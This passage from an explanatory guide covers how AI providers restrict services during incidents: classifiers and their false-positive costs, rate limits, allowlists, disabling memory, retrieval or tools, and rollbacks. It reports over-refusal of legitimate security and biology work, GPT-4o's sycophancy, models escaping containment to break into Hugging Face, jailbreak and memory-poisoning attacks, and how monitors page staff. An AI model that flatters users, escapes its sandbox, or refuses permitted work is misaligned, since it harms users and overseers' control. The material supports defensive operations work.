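An input filter alone still stops most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the attacks on their prototype, about 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% succeeded with the input classifier added, and 0.5% succeeded with both classifiers.

A hurried input filter will probably do worse than that. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to block attempts to set up a code, but an emergency filter built from a dozen examples may not recognise such attempts. Attackers who learn that only requests are checked will also switch to disguises that get past the filter. If a single answer could be disastrous, staff should therefore also check each answer together with its request before releasing it.

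Checking an answer while the user reads it saves waiting but may stop the answer too late. In tests of the improved 2025 classifiers, 117 of 10,000 attempts drew out harmful information before the output classifier stopped the answer. Holding back the whole answer until it has been checked avoids this, but every user must then wait for the model to finish.

Even the attacks that succeed may be less useful to the attacker, because disguises make the model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions. It answered 74% correctly in plain language, but only 49% under one disguise and 32% under another. The gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

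### Faults outside the classifier

A classifier only helps if the surrounding software acts on its decision. During the test of the 2025 prototype, the output classifier correctly flagged harmful text that one participant had elicited, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through, or roughly 100 words. This made it look as if the participant had found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues also found that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, and call reliable infrastructure a security requirement.

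Emergency changes are especially prone to such faults because staff make them quickly and often in several places. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks, but an engineer forgets to connect it to the mobile app, which carries a tenth of the traffic. If attacks are spread evenly across the traffic, the filter misses 14.5% of them instead of 5%. Once attackers notice, they can all use the app, and the filter catches nothing. Staff should therefore send a known attack through every route into the service and confirm that no part of the answer comes back.

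### Who gets blocked

The average rate of wrongful blocks doesn't show how unevenly a filter affects people. The improved 2025 classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26% of those in a test for experts. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 5,000 of a million requests a day, all from biologists who send 10,000 of them. The average rate is 0.5%, but the filter blocks half of the biologists' requests.

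Legitimate work in these fields can look almost identical to misuse. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic also acknowledges that penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) is part of security professionals' daily work, but Fable 5 blocks it because the classifier can't determine who is asking or whether they have permission.

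The figures from 2026 are difficult to compare because they count different things:

- At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.
- *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports two outside tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to a weaker model on about 8% of general tasks. Another firm, Vals AI, found nearly 100% refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions.
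- In August, an update cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's testing.
- In September, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with the new Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

None of these figures is a false-positive rate. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took the 5% for one, but it is a share of whole sessions and includes correct blocks. If a typical session had 20 requests, a filter that flagged 0.25% of requests at random would trigger in about 5% of sessions. The practitioner's main complaint, that ordinary defensive requests set off the filter far more often than the average suggests, is still plausible.

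The September reduction came partly from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 users look for weaknesses in source code, which Fable 5 often blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, says Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding than Claude Opus 5 does.

Programmers with no interest in security were affected too. it-daily's *False Positives* relays developers' reports that words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could trigger a block. "Unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust, so a filter that reacts to it will affect many harmless projects. The classifier that Anthropic added when it restored Fable 5 in July also flagged more routine coding. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem was, but staff can use them to choose which legitimate messages to add to their tests.

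### Refusing, rerouting or asking a person

The same false-positive rate does very different amounts of damage depending on what happens to a flagged request.

| Response | Delay | Cost | Usefulness to a wrongly blocked person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Only the check itself | Very little computing, but some customers leave | None, unless rewording helps |
| Reroute to a weaker model | The time to produce a second answer | A second answer, sometimes after a partial first one | Good for easy tasks, limited for hard ones |
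| Human review | Minutes to hours | Staff time and some loss of privacy | A full answer, if the reviewer approves |

Refusal is the safest option when any answer could be dangerous. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when someone tries to extract the model's hidden reasoning, no other model answers the request. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer begins, including in biology, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It charges only in the categories where it considers its false-positive rates lowest. Charging for blocked requests would be hard to defend during an emergency, when wrongful blocks are common.

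For Fable's other blocked subjects, the software usually reroutes the request to an Opus model, tells the user and labels the answer. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so one wrongful block can affect many later messages. If the user switches back, the old message may trigger the filter again. Companies that reach the model through their own software get no automatic rerouting unless they configure it, so a new filter could make their products stop answering.

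How much people lose when their requests are rerouted depends on the gap between the two models. On a test of long coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its general safeguards and 60.9% with looser ones. The loss is much larger on the blocked subjects. On cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 because the filter sends nearly all of those tasks to Opus 4.8. This is intentional, since rerouting is safe only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task.

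Human review preserves the most value but can require many reviewers. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the filter would flag about 5,095 of the service's million daily requests. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 425 hours a day, which is the work of 53 people on eight-hour shifts. At 0.05%, six or seven people could do it. Reviewers may also start approving messages without reading them carefully if only one in 54 is a real attack, as at the 0.5% rate.

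Reviewers also have to read private messages, which some customers won't accept. Anthropic is introducing a system in which business customers store the data on their own servers and by default do any human review themselves. This protects privacy, but in an incident the provider then depends on its customers to report what they find.

Staff can combine all three responses by setting more than one threshold. The service could refuse requests that score above 0.9 and reroute those between 0.5 and 0.9. Reviewers could read a random sample of 200 rerouted requests a day, which takes two people, and handle appeals from users who say the filter was wrong. If nearly all of the sample is harmless, staff can raise the lower threshold after checking that known attacks would still score above it.

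## Limiting who can use the system and how much

Besides filtering requests by content, staff can limit who can send requests and how many they can send. These limits can work even when every request looks harmless by itself. However, most of them apply to accounts, and one person can have many accounts.

### Blocking accounts, addresses and regions

Blocking accounts works well when only a few accounts are causing the harm. Staff only need to know which accounts sent the harmful requests. The attacker can usually open another account, but this takes longer if each new account requires something scarce, such as a payment card that no other account uses.

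If the service has no accounts, staff can block internet addresses instead. But everyone in an office or a university may share one address, so a block can cut off thousands of people. The attacker can also get a new address from a virtual private network (VPN), which passes traffic through its own servers. Staff should let address blocks expire after a few hours unless the attack is still coming from the blocked address.

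A regional limit blocks all IP addresses from a country. It can help stop a wave of abuse from one place or comply with a legal order that applies in one country, but users can get around it with VPNs. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the people behind a Russian campaign that OpenAI stopped in October used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. They mainly used it to write reports to a superior, which probably took too few requests for a usage cap to matter.

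Checking the billing country as well makes evasion harder but blocks some travellers and migrants. Nationality is even harder to establish, because an address doesn't reveal it. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US directive blocking their use by foreign nationals.

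### Pausing new sign-ups

When attackers replace accounts as fast as staff block them, staff can pause new sign-ups. If attackers hold 5,000 accounts and open 500 more each day, while staff find and block 500 a day, the total stays at 5,000. With sign-ups paused, staff working at the same rate would clear all 5,000 in ten days, although the last few would probably be harder to find. Attackers can get around the pause by buying or stealing existing accounts.

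Blocking all new users doesn't require the operator to know anything about them, but it shuts out all the honest ones. A milder version admits new users with a low cap on usage for the first week.

### Caps and the number of attempts

Caps on requests are useful when harm grows with the number of requests. OWASP's *Input threats* gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries. With a cap of one query a minute, the attack would take about 167 hours, or roughly a week, and staff may notice it in that time. The cap delays attackers less if they practise on a similar model elsewhere, because they then need few or no trial queries on the target.

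Attackers can put many questions into one request, so staff should cap tokens as well as requests, although this affects people who work with long documents. A cap on session length helps against attacks that build up over a conversation and faults that appear late in one. Staff can apply it without identifying the user, but the user can get around it by starting a new session and pasting in the old conversation, unless a token cap prevents this.

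Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, and each account is capped at 20 attempts a day. The chance of at least one success per account per day is then 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. The table shows how this chance rises with more accounts or more time.

| Accounts | Days | Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 18% | 0.2 |
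| 10 | 1 | 200 | 87% | 2 |
| 1 | 14 | 280 | 94% | 2.8 |
| 50 | 1 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

The cap per account is the same in every row of the table, so it limits an attacker only if the operator can tell which accounts belong to that attacker. If staff notice that the 50 accounts share a payment card and apply one cap to the whole group, the attacker's daily chance of success drops back to 18%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often than the table indicates.

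Even a perfectly enforced cap is much more useful against some harms than others. If 1% of attempts succeed, cutting one person from 1,000 attempts a day to 20 reduces their average daily successes from 10 to 0.2. If each success is a scam email, the cap removes 98% of the harm. But an attacker seeking instructions for a weapon needs only one success, and still has a 94% chance of getting it within two weeks. Adding a filter that cuts the success rate to 0.01% lowers that chance to about 3% for a single capped account.

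OWASP also suggests an overall cap across all users, to limit attacks from many accounts. Staff can apply the cap without identifying users, but it can block many legitimate requests. Suppose a service normally gets 10,000 requests an hour and staff cap the total at that level. If attackers send another 90,000 and the software admits requests at random, only one legitimate request in ten gets through, so the attackers cause most of the outage that staff were trying to avoid. Staff can prevent this by reserving part of the capacity for established customers. OWASP accepts exceptions to rate limits that would block safety-critical work, such as emergency dispatch.

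### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft capped use of its Bing chatbot about a week and a half after opening it to a limited group of testers. Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that the bot had told a Washington Post journalist it felt "betrayed and angry". According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week, the bot could become repetitive or reply in a tone the company hadn't intended in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft believed that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

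On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation. Microsoft then relaxed the caps in steps.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About five days later | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
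| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| By 25 March | 20 | 200 |

The session cap suited the problem well, because five turns is far below the 15 at which trouble had started. The daily cap is harder to justify, since ten short sessions shouldn't confuse the model more than one does. Microsoft defended the limits with usage data showing that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

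Many users were still unhappy. Ars Technica's *Microsoft "lobotomized" AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren't happy* reports that the bot also stopped discussing itself or its feelings, so the complaints weren't only about the caps. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media. When Microsoft announced the first increase in the caps, it acknowledged that users wanted longer chats back and said the fault had appeared in only "a handful of cases".

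Digital Trends reports that, as Microsoft relaxed the limits, the session cap slipped from eight turns to six before rising to ten. A Microsoft executive called the drop a "regression". Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reports that the cap was 20 by late March, above the original danger point. Microsoft credited engineering progress for the 8 March increase. Its announcements don't include counts of bad replies before and after each step, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the caps and how much from changes to the model.

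### Users the provider can't see

Bing's users dealt directly with Microsoft. When people use a product built on another company's model, the model's provider usually needs the deployer's help to apply the same limits.

| Limit | What the operator must know about its own users | What it needs from a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Account block | Which account sent the request | An identifier for each end user |
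| Address or regional block | Where the connection comes from | The user's address, since the provider sees only the deployer's server |
| Identity check | A verified name or organisation | Checks on end users and a way to share the results |
| Allowlist | What the customer uses the model for, and whom to call | Which of its products or users are safety-critical |
| Request or token cap | Which accounts belong together | An identifier for each end user |
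| Session limit | Which requests form one conversation | A session identifier, or a limit in the deployer's own software |
| Pause on sign-ups | When each account opened | A matching pause, or the deployer keeps admitting new users |

For example, the online shop's assistant handles 2,000 complaints an hour through one account. If the provider capped every account at 20 requests a day, the shop would reach its limit in 36 seconds. A cap high enough for the shop, 48,000 a day, would let one malicious shopper make thousands of attempts. The shop therefore has to cap each shopper itself. OWASP wants companies to document this kind of division of responsibility.

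O'Brien and colleagues note that identifying end users may require data-sharing and "know your customer" rules, like those that make banks verify their clients' identities. Even then, a dishonest deployer could invent a new identifier for every request, so a provider should also cap the deployer's whole account.

### Tighter identity checks after an attack

Identity checks are useful against attacks that depend on anonymity or many accounts, though attackers can respond with forged documents, front companies or stolen accounts. The checks also confirm only who someone is. OWASP points out that an AI agent following injected instructions still passes authentication.

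In February 2026, Anthropic tightened its checks after finding large-scale abuse of Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. They made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

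The 24,000 accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so even with a cap of 20 a day they could have made 16 million exchanges in about 33 days. Linking the accounts was more useful. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found shared payment methods and synchronised traffic across accounts.

Anthropic then strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters exploited most. This avoided making every customer prove their identity, though honest students and small companies presumably faced more checks. Anthropic gives no figures on how much fraud this prevented.

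OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another attempt, beginning in early July 2026, to extract a model's reasoning. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of it without offering hard evidence. Staff don't need to prove who employs the account owners to contain such an attack, but they do need to know which accounts are acting together.

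Other providers restricted access further. In July 2026, OpenAI paused a model that its staff were using for long tasks, because monitoring had revealed behaviour that earlier tests missed. It then restored limited internal access, according to Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 returned from its withdrawal in June only for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

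These cases differ from releases that were limited from the start, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) covers. Like a limited launch, narrowing access later disappoints people who wanted the model, but it can also break work that already depends on it.

### Running an allowlist

An allowlist is useful when staff can't identify the accounts behind an attack and a few customers can't safely lose the service. It doesn't work if attackers take over approved accounts, so the company in O'Brien and colleagues' leaked-model scenario rejects this option.

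OpenAI has run a vetting scheme for security work since February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warns that the company's safeguards may affect legitimate security workers while it adjusts them. By April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Developments Today's *OpenAI is separating cyber defense access from consumer AI safety rules* adds that individuals in the highest tier need a phishing-resistant login method from June. This is a sensible precaution because attackers have a reason to steal vetted accounts.

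A company that starts vetting customers during an incident will probably be too late. If 1,000 customers apply on the first day and each check takes half an hour, ten reviewers need more than six working days. The company should have most of the list of approved customers ready beforehand, including a contact who answers at night, and test that listed accounts keep working when all others are off.

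### Who counts as essential

The provider usually decides who gets access, but it has a financial reason to favour its largest customers. A government may be better placed to judge public need, though it could favour its political allies. When the Trump administration approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, Matt O'Brien reports.

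An OpenAI researcher told Axios that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) proposes that access should reach defenders broadly but grow with trust, validation and safeguards. Any test of trust favours organisations that can easily prove who they are. Developments Today lists Cisco, Cloudflare and Intel among the launch partners for a less restricted model. Some developers on major open-source projects could get discounted access to related tools, but a small hospital's only security engineer may need help just as badly.

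When a provider limits access, it is fairer to rank customers by how a day without the system would affect people, and by whether the customer has a fallback, than by how much the customer pays. An ambulance service that pays $500 a month and uses the model to sort calls would then come before a bank's marketing department that pays $500,000. The provider can publish this rule before any incident and have someone outside the sales team apply it.

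Customers also need a quick way to appeal, because lists contain mistakes. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* relays a TechCrunch report from August 2026 that five vetted researchers had lost access to OpenAI's scheme. OpenAI blamed a technical error. During an incident, a mistake like that could leave a defender without the tool on the days they need it most.

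People who lose access may turn to models that the provider can't restrict. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face fought the intrusion with a Chinese model running on its own servers. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* presents the incident as a case where safeguards affected attacker and defender differently. Hugging Face had the skill and hardware to run its own model, but a customer without either depends on the provider for an alternative. The provider should therefore state in the restriction notice which weaker model or manual service is still available, how to appeal, and when staff will next review the list.

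## Switching off tools, memory, data sources and features, or falling back to another model

Limiting accounts does little when the fault is inside the system and ordinary requests trigger it. Staff can instead switch off the part the harm comes through and keep the rest running for everyone. CoSAI lists different measures for a plain chat model, a model with memory, a model with retrieval and an agent with tools. The table builds on that list and adds what users and investigators lose with each measure.

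| System | What staff can switch off or change | What users lose | Evidence the change may destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat model | One feature, the system prompt or the temperature | The feature, or some variety in the answers | The old prompt and settings, if staff overwrite them |
| Model with memory | Suspicious records, new writes or the whole memory | Saved preferences and earlier conversations | The planted record and the time it appeared |
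| Model with retrieval | One file, one source or the whole document store | Answers that depend on those documents | The link between a logged answer and the text behind it |
| Agent with tools | One tool, its write access, its credentials or its network connection | Finished tasks, or speed if a person has to approve them | The agent's working state, and any logs it can no longer send |

Staff should switch off the smallest part of the system that every harmful request passes through. If they switch off less, the attack still has another route, and if they switch off more, users lose functions they could safely have kept.

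If staff don't know which part that is, they can switch off more than necessary, then narrow the search on an isolated copy. Suppose one of the online shop's 16 document sources makes the assistant overpay refunds in one run out of five. Engineers connect eight of the sources to the copy and replay the request 20 times. If the fault appears, the bad source is among those eight; otherwise, it is almost certainly among the other eight. Repeatedly halving the remaining group this way takes four rounds, or at most 80 replays, to find the source. The method can fail if the fault needs two sources at once.

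### Features of a chat model

A plain chat model has few parts to disconnect, so staff mostly change its settings or remove a feature. CoSAI suggests lowering the temperature, among other measures, but this helps only with rare faults. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares those probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If a harmful continuation had a 1% chance and a harmless one 99%, the harmful one's chance falls to about 0.01%. But if a jailbreak has raised the harmful continuation's chance to 60%, the same change raises it to 69%.

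Google announced on 22 February 2024 that it would pause its Gemini chatbot's generation of images of people while it worked on an improved version (Fortune, 2024). The feature had launched about three weeks earlier and was producing historically inaccurate pictures. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gives two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and the model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

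The pause restricted less than a full shutdown would have, but it also blocked harmless pictures, such as someone walking a dog. A narrower block would have needed a reliable way to recognise the requests that went wrong. Those requests included ordinary historical subjects, so a list of forbidden words would probably have missed many of them.

Google announced the feature's return on 28 August (Android Authority, *Everyone can now try Google's most advanced image generator*, 2024), 188 days after the pause began. Paying subscribers would get early access over the following days, starting in English, according to Google's *New in Gemini*. Google had replaced the old image model with a newer one, Imagen 3, and improved its tests. The feature still excluded photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of minors.

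Free users waited about a year for the feature to return. Li, in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, found it working on only some free accounts around February 2025. Google could keep the feature off for so long partly because it had withdrawn it soon after launch, as Microsoft did with Tay. The pause was also far longer than the two weeks that Nelson and colleagues suggest for a temporary measure, so a company in this position should plan for the restriction to be a lasting change to the product.

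### Memory that an attacker has written to

CoSAI describes an attack in which a user with no special access asks questions that lead an agent to save false reasoning in its memory. In one example, an agent that advises shoppers later follows the planted reasoning when it makes recommendations to other people. Deleting the attacker's conversation wouldn't help, because the false record is in memory that all the shoppers share.

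CoSAI's sample procedure suspends access to the suspicious part of the memory and isolates the session. Analysts receive a snapshot and compare the suspicious records with earlier harmless ones. They then delete or relabel the bad records and reset the agent only if the attack has affected how it plans. Starting with a full reset would erase every user's saved preferences.

Japan AISI wants operators to be able to control memory writes separately from an agent's other functions. Blocking writes stops attackers from planting new records but leaves those already planted active. If staff block only reads, planted records can't influence answers, but attackers can keep adding more that could affect answers once reads resume. Staff should therefore block both until they know which records are bad. Users can still get answers in the meantime, though they have to repeat what the assistant used to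 remember.

A general test after the clean-up can miss a planted record, because the agent may retrieve it only when someone mentions a particular product or customer. If the attacker chose one product out of 50,000, a test of 500 random products has a 1% chance of including it. Testers should ask about the names and numbers that appear in the suspicious records.

### One file in a retrieval source

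In Japan AISI's example of personal data in a retrieval source, what operators can do depends on whether they can isolate a single file or table. Suppose the shop's assistant uses 40,000 documents, and someone has accidentally added a spreadsheet with 6,000 customers' addresses. The software has split the documents into 300,000 passages and stored them in an index. The spreadsheet makes up 500 of those passages, each covering 12 customers. The assistant then gives a shopper a stranger's address.

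If every passage is labelled with the name of its file, staff can look up the passage behind that answer, identify the spreadsheet and hide all 500 of its passages. This removes less than 0.2% of the index, all of it material the assistant shouldn't have had. Deleting only the original spreadsheet would leave the passages in the index, where the assistant could still read them.

If the passages aren't labelled with file names, staff have to search for text that looks like an address. A search that finds 98% of the passages leaves ten in place, so 120 customers remain exposed. Staff can disconnect a larger group of documents, such as everything from one department, but only if the index keeps the groups separate. Otherwise they have to disconnect the whole document store. The assistant then has no refund policy to read and may guess, so the shop probably has to take it offline because of one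 misplaced file.

Rebuilding the index takes 100 minutes at 50 passages a second, and it puts the addresses back if nobody has found the spreadsheet. It is better to prepare a small backup index of documents that staff have already checked, like the backup FAQ in Japan AISI's call-centre scenario. If 200 checked documents are enough to answer 70% of complaints, the assistant can still handle 1,400 of its 2,000 an hour, and the rest can go to a form.

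Staff should hide the passages rather than delete them. Logs often record only a passage's number, and staff can't use that number to look up the text once the passage is deleted. The shop would then struggle to work out whose addresses it had disclosed, and to whom.

Hiding an item is also a suitable response to deliberate tampering. CoSAI's procedure for a poisoned product catalogue is to temporarily remove the item from the index, have people check its tags, and then regenerate the index entries. The tag check matters because an attacker can change an item's ranking by editing its tags, without touching its title or description. Shoppers can't find the item through the assistant until the review is over.

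### Restricting an agent

For agents, CoSAI recommends disabling tools, strengthening authorisation and checking that each agent has only the access it needs. Japan AISI recommends separate controls for each module and each call to an outside service. In the version of its warehouse scenario with the better outcome, monitoring finds a command hidden in a report and blocks an unauthorised shipment, while the company's other operations continue. Japan AISI also recommends an isolated control interface with higher privileges than the agent, so that the controls keep working when the agent malfunctions.

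In read-only mode, an agent can look things up but can't change anything. The shop's assistant could find an order and explain the refund policy but couldn't issue a refund. Staff should enforce this by giving the agent credentials without write access, because hidden text that has already misdirected the agent could also override a system prompt instruction not to make changes. Read-only mode doesn't prevent leaks through web addresses, like the one in the EchoLeak flaw, so staff also have to limit which sites the agent can open.

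Human approval keeps the refund tool available but slows it down. If 15% of the 2,000 hourly complaints end in a refund, clerks have 300 refunds an hour to check. At two minutes each, that takes ten clerks. They should check the order and payment records rather than rely on the agent's summary, which may repeat the attacker's claims. The shop could approve refunds under $20 automatically, but an attacker who noticed could request many small ones, so it would also need a daily limit on the total.

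Removing a tool from an agent doesn't revoke the credentials the tool uses. If they have leaked, an attacker can use them without the agent, so staff should revoke them too. Under CoSAI's procedure for stolen cloud credentials, staff isolate the affected machine and revoke both temporary and long-lived credentials. CoSAI's case studies include the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, in which an attacker used temporary credentials to open more than 700 storage areas and take data on over 106 million people. The role behind those credentials had more access than it needed.

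Staff are also more reluctant to revoke broad keys. If the refund tool shares a key with the checkout, revoking that key stops the shop from taking payments. If each tool had its own key, the shop would lose only automatic refunds.

Cutting network access blocks routes that nobody has listed, such as connections opened by code the agent writes and runs. Allowing only a few approved addresses is safer than blocking known bad ones. Staff must then check what each approved service can reach, because a service with its own internet connection may pass on the agent's requests. They should also keep the logging connection open, or protect a local copy of the logs, so that the investigation doesn't lose its records.

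### Tasks left half-finished

Any of these measures can interrupt a task. Suppose the assistant closes a complaint, pays the refund and then emails the customer. If staff disable the refund tool after the first step, the complaint is closed but the customer never gets the money. If they stop the assistant after it pays but before it records the payment, it may pay again when it restarts.

Staff can find the missing refunds by comparing closed complaints with payment records. To prevent double payments, the shop can give each refund a unique number that the payment system accepts only once.

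Staff can also refuse new tasks and let the current ones finish. At 2,000 complaints an hour and three minutes each, about 100 are in progress at any moment. If the attack does $50,000 of harm an hour, that is $25 per complaint, so letting all 100 finish costs up to $2,500. If staff stop the system at once, clerks must check 100 unfinished tasks, which costs about $250 at five minutes each and $30 an hour. An immediate stop is therefore cheaper. If the harm were only $1,000 an hour, letting the tasks finish would be cheaper, because it would cost at most $50.

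This comparison assumes that clerks can repair an interrupted task. Stopping may be more dangerous than continuing when a robot is holding a load or an agent has converted only half of a database to a new format. For such tasks, engineers should define safe stopping points before they deploy the agent.

### OpenAI's response to the July 2026 incident

OpenAI applied several of these restrictions to its own research systems after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An earlier, narrower response had failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company opened a security incident on 5 July, after an internal server that supplied software packages went down. Staff blocked one known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server.

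OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations before the people leading the response understood the wider problem. Another team had seen warning signs in May. Rebuilding the server had also cleared material that later proved central to understanding the incident. On 19 July, OpenAI again began stopping evaluation runs.

This time OpenAI restricted much more. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that it paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Because the rule depended on what a run could do, staff could apply it without knowing which runs had a problem. OpenAI restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume.

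In an update to its first notice of the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Unlike deletion, this keeps the model available as evidence.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI paused it partly because of the incident and partly because preliminary evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. On 26 August, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

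When work resumed, OpenAI required stronger isolation for runs that execute untrusted code and began separating risky workloads from the internet, so that compromising one service wouldn't be enough to reach it. The strictest rules applied to Astra and to cybersecurity work. Engineers moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, and many of the Astra and cybersecurity workloads stayed paused until they had been moved.

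OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the monitoring covers every use of the model with tools. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at each token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored.

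When a critical security boundary has likely been violated, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good default because uncertainty leads to a pause instead of a longer discussion, but it's slow for an agent. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detection, so an hour could pass before anyone stops the run, and an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that hour.

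### Returning to an earlier version

If the fault is in the model itself, staff can switch to a fallback model. The previous version is often the easiest choice, because the company has already run it at full scale.

OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively agreeable, a fault called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched early reactions over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

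The faulty version was therefore in full use for two to three days before the prompt change, and for about four before the rollback was complete. The number of users partly explains the pace of the rollback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's use at 500 million people a week. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying on the Tuesday that free users were already back on the old version and paying users would follow.

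Changing the prompt first was sensible, because it is much quicker than replacing the model across a large service. OpenAI also rolled back the update without waiting for a full diagnosis. Several days later it had only an early assessment, that several changes that looked good individually had worked badly together. A rollback needs only good evidence that the old version behaves better. However, users also lost the update's intended improvements, including fresher data.

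An earlier version may have the same fault in a milder form. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update, so the previous version was probably somewhat sycophantic too. OpenAI had also seen cases where users' saved memories made the problem worse, and replacing the model doesn't change those memories. Two versions often share a base model, training data, documents and tools, and a fault in any of these remains after a rollback.

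Sometimes nobody can tell which version of a model came before the fault. In a scenario from Japan AISI, a company fine-tunes a supplier's model on data from several sources, some of it mislabelled, and keeps too few records to show when it added the bad data. With complete training histories, the company could have identified the dataset and restored the model to a safe state. Companies should therefore store a list of training data and test results with every version they might want to return to.

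### Rerouting to another model

Falling back to a model from a different developer avoids faults in the first developer's training, but the same attack may still work. In a CoSAI case study, reusable prompt injection templates worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, which come from three developers, though newer models may resist them. Before switching, staff can replay the saved attack on the fallback model, with its tools disconnected, to see whether it works.

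Switching models can also break products that depend on the original model. Suppose the shop's software expects each answer in a fixed format, and the fallback gets the format wrong 2% of the time. If a task needs five answers in a row, about 10% of tasks fail (1 − 0.98^5). The fallback may also follow the old system prompt differently or accept less text, so long conversations no longer fit.

If engineers replace the embedding model behind the document search, the assistant may retrieve the wrong documents until they rebuild the whole index, because numbers from two embedding models generally aren't comparable. The fallback model also needs enough servers. If it normally handles 2% of traffic, it needs 50 times its usual capacity to handle all of it. A deployer can find most of these problems beforehand by sending the fallback model a small share of real requests every week.

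### Handing the work to people

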